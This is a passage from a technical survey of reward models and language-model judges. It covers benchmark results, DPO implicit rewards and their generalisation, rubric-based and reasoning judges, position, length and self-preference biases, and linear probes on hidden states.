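RM-Bench tests whether attractive style affects a model's scores. The Preference part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) uses Chatbot Arena votes and comes closest of the seven benchmarks to measuring what ordinary users prefer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.3 on PPE Preference, its lowest score on the seven but still 15 points above the earlier Skywork model of the same size. On a separate set of the team's own human judgements, the Llama model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

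The same model also did about as well as the language models that had helped label its training data. Liu and colleagues combined all of those models into one judge, which averaged 86.0. The judge was better at correctness (89.6 on PPE Correctness, against 83.4) and slightly worse at predicting users' votes (75.7, against 77.3).

The ranking of the models varies by benchmark. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests more varied preferences, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 70.0% and the Llama model scores 68.0%. Both scores are far below the averages in the table, so even with extensive curation, a reward model has trouble when preferences depart from the common pattern.

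### Predicting several attributes and weighing them by prompt

A preference pair records which response won but not why. Some datasets contain ratings instead, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for honesty, and developers often reduce these to pairs. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out that this gives a pair rated 5 and 1 the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts the ratings themselves and combines them afterwards.

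One reward model starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights are frozen. A linear regression on its final hidden state predicts 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the predicted attributes. Of the two added parts, only the small network is trained on preference pairs, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

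The weights let the same qualities count differently for different requests. Suppose response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a mathematics question, the network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, so A scores 0.74 overall and B scores 0.54. For a question about dangerous chemicals, it might use weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so B scores higher, 0.82 to 0.32.

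Most attribute scores rose with response length, so any weighted sum of them would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score. They chose the multiple that brought the attribute's correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model that supplied its hidden states. It improved on reasoning, safety and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its design. The advantage mostly disappears on other tests. Liu and colleagues report that ArmoRM averages 67.4 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for the model it was built on. On Chatbot Arena votes, ArmoRM scores lower, at 60.6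 compared with 63.1. The separate attributes make it easier to see why a response scored well, but there is little evidence that they make the prediction more accurate.

### Reading the reward from token probabilities

Rafailov and colleagues derived the implicit reward, which needs no score layer, while looking for a way to avoid reinforcement learning.

Their starting point is what reinforcement learning from human feedback tries to achieve. For a given reward $r$, it looks for a generator $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

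$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets how much a given distance costs. This problem has an exact solution. The best generator multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

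Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi_r$, the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the generator that maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the generator:

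$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. This leaves the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and tunes the language model directly on preference pairs.

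If β = 0.1 and the log-ratio is +5 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, the tuned model makes the preferred response about 148 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one about one-twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.3. Their difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability is 0.69, the same as for the scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and the loss is again 0.37. Over a response of 200 tokens, the factor of 148 amounts to making each token about 2.5% more probable on average.

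Dropping the last term also fixes the level of the scores, but scores for different prompts still aren't comparable. A model's probabilities add up to one, so tuning can't make every response to a prompt more probable. An implicit reward therefore measures how a response compares with others to the same prompt, whether those responses are all good or all bad.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every group of equivalent reward functions has a member with this form. An implicit reward can therefore, in principle, represent any preferences that a score layer can. Many published models have already had DPO training, so they can serve as predictors without further training. Computing the reward also requires the reference model. When that model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) suggests setting the reference probability to one. The score is then the response's log-probability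 times β, which tends to be lower for longer responses.

The checkpoint that best predicts preferences may not be the best one for writing responses. In experiments on HH-RLHF, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as the model moved away from the reference model, but the trained model's win rate against the reference model rose and then fell.

### Where implicit rewards generalise worse, and where better

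On *RMGAP*, an implicit reward from a DPO-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 55.4% accurate, while the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models were 68.0% and 70.0% accurate. The three models were trained on different data, so most of the gap could come from the training pairs. A fair comparison of implicit rewards and explicit reward models needs the same base model and training pairs for both.

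Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran the first large comparison of this kind, on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In three of their five settings, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. In the fourth, they trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the fifth, they kept the prompts but had a different model write the responses. On pairs like those in training, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the reward model was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average across the five settings, and 7% lower at most.

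Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested changes in wording separately from changes in subject. To change only the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. Their averages show that an implicit reward isn't simply a weaker reward model.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward |
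|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten points more accurate than the explicit reward model on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, the two were level on chat, but only because both were close to guessing. The largest gap between them came when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The implicit reward's accuracy on mathematics fell from 97.2% to 51.5% when the pairs came from another source.

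On familiar chat data, Lin and colleagues found no difference, while Razin and colleagues found one of more than ten points. Training settings may partly explain the disagreement. Lin and colleagues trained the implicit reward for two passes and the reward model for one, with different learning rates.

### Why wording affects an implicit reward more

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of a response the model hasn't seen. They simplify by holding the hidden states fixed, so that only the final layer learns. For a reward model, the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

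$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

where η is the size of the step and $g$ is the strength of the push, 0.31 in the worked pair. The new response gains if its hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Its actual words don't appear in the formula. Language models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of a good answer gains too.

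An implicit reward depends on an answer's exact words. Suppose the possible one-word answers to a prompt are "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Nope", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". One training step raises the number from which softmax computes the probability of "Yes", lowers the number for "No", and leaves the numbers for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged. Since the four probabilities must add up to one, those of "Sure" and "Nope" shrink by the same proportion, and the model learns nothing about which of the two is better. Razin and colleagues prove that in this single-token case an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on answers absent from training. A reward model can correctly rank "Sure" above "Nope" if the hidden states for "Sure" and "Yes" are alike.

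With longer responses the effect can reverse. Different ways of expressing agreement share probability at the same points in a text, so making one more probable can make the others less probable. Razin and colleagues tested this by writing four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and training models to score agreement higher. Both kinds of reward ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was about 2% accurate, almost always scoring disagreement higher. Training could change all of the models' weights, so the result doesn't depend on the simplification in the theory.

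Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward can recognize correct answers even when its language model doesn't write them. This counts against a rival explanation, that an implicit reward might be held back where writing a correct answer is harder than checking one, because training the model to score good responses highly also trains it to produce them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is thought to be very hard in general. They trained a model with a billion parameters to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the model wrote no valid routes, but its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the reward model.

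To score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin δ, the tuned model needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.8 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 3,000. A model that began with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer could therefore learn to score every correct answer above every wrong one and still have only about a three-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

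Razin and colleagues also ruled out two technical causes of the gap. It remained when they trained reward models on the hidden states of all the tokens in a response, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. They don't explain why implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code after training on chat. A developer who already has a DPO-tuned model should therefore test its implicit reward on the material it will score before training a separate reward model.

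### Rewards from a model without preference training

Some researchers argue that a language model contains a usable reward before it has seen any preference pairs. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward it extracts from an ordinary language model is equivalent to one from offline inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a goal from recorded behaviour. The recorded behaviour is the training text, with each token as an action. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a similar proof. Both papers derive the reward from the model's logits, the numbers that softmax converts into probabilities.

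In the standard version of this calculation, the reward for a token is its logit minus a term that summarises all the logits at the next position. When the rewards are added over a whole response, with all tokens weighted equally, these terms cancel against the softmax normalisation, leaving the log-probability of the response plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Ranking responses to the same prompt by total reward is therefore the same as ranking them by raw probability, which is biased towards short answers. To get a different ranking, a developer would have to correct for length or weight the tokens differently.

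The theorem also assumes that the text demonstrates the goal. A model trained on web pages has learned what people write, including much that nobody would choose as an assistant's answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the single tokens that Google's Gemma models find most probable with those that reward models score highest. The reward models' rankings ran from "Love" to "Despair". The probability rankings were messier, with words such as "The" and "A" near the top of many lists. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked high for the untuned models but not for the instruction-tuned models or the reward models. Subtracting each token's log-probability for a "worst" question from its log-probability for a "best" question brought the newer and larger models' rankings closer to those of the reward models.

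## Asking a language model to judge

A developer can show an existing language model a response and ask for a verdict in words. This is more direct than using the probability the model gives the response, which is a poor guide to whether people will like it. The developer can change the judging criteria by rewriting the instructions, and the model can generate reasons along with the verdict.

### Rating, comparing and ranking

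*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rating one response, choosing between two, and ranking several. Choosing between two is closest to what human annotators do, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as candidates are added. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while rating each candidate once takes 16 ratings.

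A judge that rates responses in whole numbers from 1 to 10 often gives two responses the same rating, and a tie earns only half a point in pairwise accuracy. One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose 7 is the most probable rating for both responses. For the first, the judge gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which average to 7.2. For the second, the probabilities of 6 and 8 are swapped and the average is 6.8, so the first response wins. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, but a developer can instead ask for several ratings of each response and add them up. A developer with access to the model's weights can also read a finer rating from its hidden states.

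### Newer judges have improved mainly at correctness

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with a single comparison prompt and no special training. The table shows how often eight of them matched the labels on two benchmarks. MT-Bench's labels come from people's choices, while JudgeBench's labels mark the one correct response in each pair. The MT-Bench figures leave out pairs that people called a tie.

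| Judge | MT-Bench (human choices) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by almost 15 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but agreement with people hardly changed. There may be little left to gain on MT-Bench, because two people agree on 81% of its untied votes, which puts the ceiling on agreement between 81% and 89%. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models might do better with their normal settings.

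The researchers warn that such percentages flatter the judges. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge's verdict matches the label, and $p_e$ is how often it would match by chance. On MT-Bench the 21 judges have kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between these values and the agreement percentages to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If guessing is right a third of the time, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and kappa appears to include. The judges are fairly good at picking the response people prefer but much worse at recognising when they have no preference.

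### A rubric and the verdict it produces

A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. A person can write one for a whole task, or the judge can write one for each prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges to do the latter. One of their examples is the request "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Response B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a healthcare provider. The judge wrote this rubric:

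| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% |
| Clarity | 20% |
| Helpfulness | 10% |

The judge's stated reason for giving accuracy a high weight was that medical information needs to be correct. It then criticized some of the symptoms listed in A, such as skin lesions and vision loss, as atypical of sickle-cell disease, and chose B, which matched the label. The reasoning is less convincing than the verdict, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and vision loss is a known complication.

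Some rubrics consist of yes-or-no requirements instead. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 of them for 5,000 conversations. The judge checks each requirement separately, and a response's score depends on which ones it meets.

Rubrics help most when the criteria are easy to state. Chen, Dong and colleagues gave eight judge configurations the same tasks with and without a rubric. On research reports, the rubric raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, only GPT-5.2 improved, from 52.7% to 57.2%, and the other seven stayed level or got slightly worse.

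A judge's accuracy also depends on the quality of its rubric. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-27B, without further training, on difficult chat questions. The model scored 59.1% without written principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to the right answer. The best principles therefore added 8.9 points, but selecting them required the correct labels, which are not available for new responses.

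### Training a judge to reason

Prompted judges have usually not been trained to predict human choices. RM-R1 trains an ordinary chat model, such as Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, to do this in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce worked examples token by token, as in ordinary language-model training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the examples, which gave a rubric, an evaluation and a verdict for each of about 8,700 preference pairs. Roughly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, so Chen, Li and colleagues gave those cases to OpenAI's o3 with the right answer and had it write corrected versions.

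The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. The model first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat it writes a rubric, and for mathematics or code it solves the problem itself before looking at the two answers. It writes seven judgments of each pair. A judgment earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same pair:

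$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_7)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_7)}$$

If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90. Each correct judgment then gets a weight of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the correct judgments and less likely to write the wrong ones. If all seven verdicts are the same, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. A penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model keeps the writing from degenerating. The reward doesn't depend on the reasons given, so a judgment with a bad argument and the right verdict counts as a success.

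Chen, Li and colleagues also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same pairs to give only the answer, without reasoning. It averaged 77.4 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 81.2 for RM-R1. Most of the difference came from RMB (65.9 against 73.0), and the two scored almost the same on RewardBench (90.9 against 91.4). Reasoning therefore helped, but data can matter more. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which writes no reasoning, averages 91.9 on these three benchmarks after training on 26 million curated pairs.

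The RM-R1 team also removed one source from its training data, which made up about 30% of a popular Skywork dataset, because every rejected response in it contained a formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked. A model could have learned to predict the labels from the marker alone. About two-thirds of the remaining pairs concern mathematics, code or other reasoning.

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu, Wang and colleagues built from Gemma-2-27B, uses a similar reward but rates responses instead of choosing between them. It reads one or more responses together, writes principles and a critique, and gives each response a rating from 1 to 10. For the first stage of training, the team sampled judgments from existing models and discarded the wrong ones, along with any pair that the model had judged correctly every time. They also tried including the right answer in the prompt, but the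 resulting critiques sometimes reached it through shortcuts. In the second stage, the reward is +1 if the best response gets the highest rating and −1 otherwise.

DeepSeek-GRM, a language-model judge, correctly predicted 64.7% of 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena. A Bradley-Terry reward model that the team trained from the same base model on compatible data reached 68.3%. DeepSeek-GRM had the higher average over four benchmarks, 69.9 against 68.6, mainly because of large leads on RewardBench and RMB. A developer who mostly cares about users' votes would have been better off with the simpler Bradley-Terry model.

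### Pooling several verdicts

A judge that samples its text can write different reasoning on each attempt, so a developer can ask it repeatedly and combine the results. Running a reward model again adds nothing, because it gives the same response the same score every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffled the responses before each of the judge's attempts and added up the ratings. Eight ratings from 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80, so ties are less common than with a single rating.

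| Judge, all on Gemma-2-27B | One sample | Eight samples | Thirty-two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with a filter | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The filter is a separate reward model that learned to predict whether a critique leads to the right answer. It keeps the half of the judgments with the highest predicted chance of being right.

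Most of the gain from pooling comes from the first eight samples. If a judge were right on 67.9% of two-way choices and its errors were independent, the majority of 33 verdicts would be right about 98% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM gained only three points from 32 samples, so its errors must be largely the same from one attempt to the next, and pooling can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

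The table also overstates the practical gain. A single judgment scores 69.9 if the model always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling. Using 32 samples without the filter scores 1.1 points higher but takes 32 times the computation.

### Stories from Reddit

Creative writing is a hard test for judges because there is often no correct answer to check against. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to a prompt and vote on each other's work. In each pair, the story with more upvotes is labelled as preferred. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and the preferred one had to lead by at least 25%. It also had to have been posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being visible for longer.

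Fein and colleagues tried several prompts for the judges and showed them each of the 2,480 test pairs in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71.0%, GPT-4.1 at 70.2% and o4-mini at 70.0%. Llama-3.1-8B got 58.1%. A Bradley-Terry reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 78% after training on 43,827 other pairs. A small Qwen judge that answered with a single letter did about as well.

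The trained judge did worse when Fein and colleagues taught it to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. It learned by imitating explanations that GPT-4.1 had written for the training pairs, and it scored 72%. No reinforcement learning followed, so the result doesn't rule out that the RM-R1 method would help.

The reward model's 78% accuracy was measured on Reddit votes for stories written by people. To test it on machine-written stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Human readers preferred its top choice 56.4% of the time. On five other tests of writing preferences, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, and on three of them it was below 50% or within about two points of it. LitBench therefore shows that targeted training can beat a much larger prompted judge at predicting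 one community's taste, but it gives little evidence that the trained model recognises good writing in general.

### One model behind the 81.8%

WritingPreferenceBench removes many of the clues that judges usually rely on. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 20 language models to creative-writing requests in English and Chinese, and filtered out those with factual mistakes or serious grammatical errors. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. It has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

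Ying and colleagues report an average accuracy of 52.7% for four ordinary reward models and 53.9% for 14 prompted judges. They also report 81.8% for reasoning reward models, but that figure is the English score of a single model.

| Reasoning reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

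The average of these six results is 64.6%. All three models belong to the RM-R1 family, and the best of them here, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, does worse than the 14-billion-parameter model on the RM-R1 team's own benchmarks, averaging 73.9 against 79.6. Its score of 81.8% on 1,200 English pairs is far too high to be luck, but it is evidence about one model, not about reasoning in general. An ordinary reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, within a tenth of a point of the larger reasoning model. The prompted judges show no benefit from reasoning either. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English without reasoning, while Claude 4 Opus with extended thinking scored 61.0% and o3 scored 48.1%.

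The 52.7% average is also uncertain. Two of the four ordinary reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, probably because of a copying error. The length matching is looser than the description suggests. In English, the lengths of the preferred responses vary about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

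Newer judges haven't clearly improved on this material. In 2026, Chen, Dong and colleagues tested judges on a subset of the benchmark, and scores ranged from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B with thinking enabled. Their test included no Claude or Gemini model and no reasoning reward model, so the 81.8% result still hasn't been directly replicated.

### Preference for a position

Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. To measure this, researchers show each pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same position both times, which means it has changed its choice of response. The table gives results from Chen, Dong and colleagues on WritingPreferenceBench pairs, where this rate ranged from 10.6% to 78.7% across judges. The last column is calculated from the other two. A judge that changes its choice is right in one of the two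 orders, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the choice changes with order | Implied accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
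| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 is the most consistent judge, but its accuracy is only slightly better than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changes its choice on most pairs but is correct on about 72% of the rest. The pairs it judges consistently are probably easier, but a developer could still use those verdicts and send the other pairs to people.

Position bias varies with the task as well as the judge. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found DeepSeek-V4-Flash close to neutral. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second position, choosing it in both orders for 794 pairs and choosing the first position in both orders for only one pair. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that forced choices changed with order in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

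Asking a judge the same question twice can miss position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it chose one of the two positions 69% of the time when it should have been 50%. Showing the judge two identical texts can also miss the bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude judges always called identical texts a tie, but order affected their verdicts when only one of the texts had citations.

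The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and treat a changed choice as a tie. This keeps either response from benefiting from its position, but it doubles the number of judgments and can leave few pairs with a winner. In the evaluations for *WARP* (2026), it produced ties in 46% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4 and in 63% to 71% for DeepSeek V3.2. It doesn't raise average pairwise accuracy, because a tie earns half a point, the same as the average of one right and one wrong judgment.

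Rating one response at a time avoids this bias, but the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores may also bias the rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position, then combines the results. With a five-point scale, this method requires ten judgments per response.

### Preference for length

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two responses. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, far less than earlier studies had found. They used only one prompt and caution that the result may not hold for other prompts. Correlation is also an imperfect measure of bias, because a good judge should prefer the longer answer when it is better.

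Long reports are still a problem for language-model judges. In one case from Chen, Dong and colleagues, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed the orientation. Qwen3-Max rated it 9.26 and people rated it 5.87.

The most direct remedy for length bias in trained judges and reward models is to balance the training data. The longer story won in 65% of LitBench's original pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this step strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

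### Preference for the judge's own answers

A judge may favour text from its own model, but a high rating alone doesn't show this, since the text may be good. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests for self-preference using requirements that a program can check. It measures how often a judge passes a requirement that a response failed, then divides the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B.

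GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts on these tests were correct and the ratio compares two kinds of fairly rare error. The mistakes a strong programming model still makes are also likely to be subtle. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether such subtlety explains earlier findings of self-preference. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and checked whether the judge favoured it just as often. On general chat requests, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 points more than for the substitutes. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Most of the judges in these experiments are older and weaker than GPT-5, so some of its self-preference may be real. Pombal and colleagues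 report that the bias persists when they control for difficulty.

Hiding the names of the models is an easy precaution. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own and lower scores to anything labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, the self-preference disappeared. However, their task had no generated text, where style can reveal which model is the author. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that even with the names hidden, judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did.

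A judge is safer when it comes from a different family than the models it compares. When that isn't possible, a developer can pool judges from several families. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on following instructions, a majority vote of five judges, one per family, reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Self-preference was also much stronger when the open-weight judges compared two responses directly than when they rated each one separately.

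## Training a probe on hidden states

A developer who has a language model's weights can predict preferences from the model's hidden states instead of prompting it for a written verdict. The model, called the reader, processes a prompt and a finished response. A probe is trained to turn some of the resulting hidden states into a score, while the reader's weights stay fixed.

Wichers (2020) proposed an early version of the idea for game-playing agents in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*. Wichers argued that an agent trained to act around people would learn something about their preferences as a by-product, and that a developer could extract those preferences from the agent's network. Wichers expected this to generalise better than human feedback alone, because the agent would have seen far more situations than people could label. A similar argument applies to language models,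 whose training text contains a lot about what people like.

### The procedure

The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose a reader and the text to give it. The simplest input is the prompt followed by the response, but a developer can also add a request to judge the response.
2. Choose a layer and turn its hidden states into one vector per response. The usual choices are the hidden state of the last token and the average over all the response's tokens.
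3. For each preference pair, subtract the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers, to the differences.

The last step needs examples of both outcomes, or the regression could succeed by always answering "yes". *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the common solution of entering each difference in the data twice, once unchanged with the label 1 and once with its sign reversed and the label 0. The researchers fit a separate probe at every layer to find where in the model the preference becomes readable.

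Probes usually work worse on early layers. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of trained probes rose steadily until about 40–50% of the way through the model and then levelled off. The last layer was still among the best, and it is the easiest to obtain with common software. The layer can also affect which qualities a probe detects. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which fits a linear layer to a fixed model of images and text, reports that probes with similar benchmark scores can have different strengths.

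### Why a linear probe is a Bradley-Terry model

Let $h_{x,y}$ be the vector for response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *w* be the probe's list of weights. The probe's prediction for a pair is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\langle w,\;h_{x,y_1}-h_{x,y_2}\rangle\big)=\sigma\big(\langle w,h_{x,y_1}\rangle-\langle w,h_{x,y_2}\rangle\big)$$

The second form follows because a weighted sum of differences equals the difference of the weighted sums. If we write $r(x,y)=\langle w,h_{x,y}\rangle$, the second form becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. The score $r$ has the same form as a reward model's, with *w* in place of the score layer's weights.

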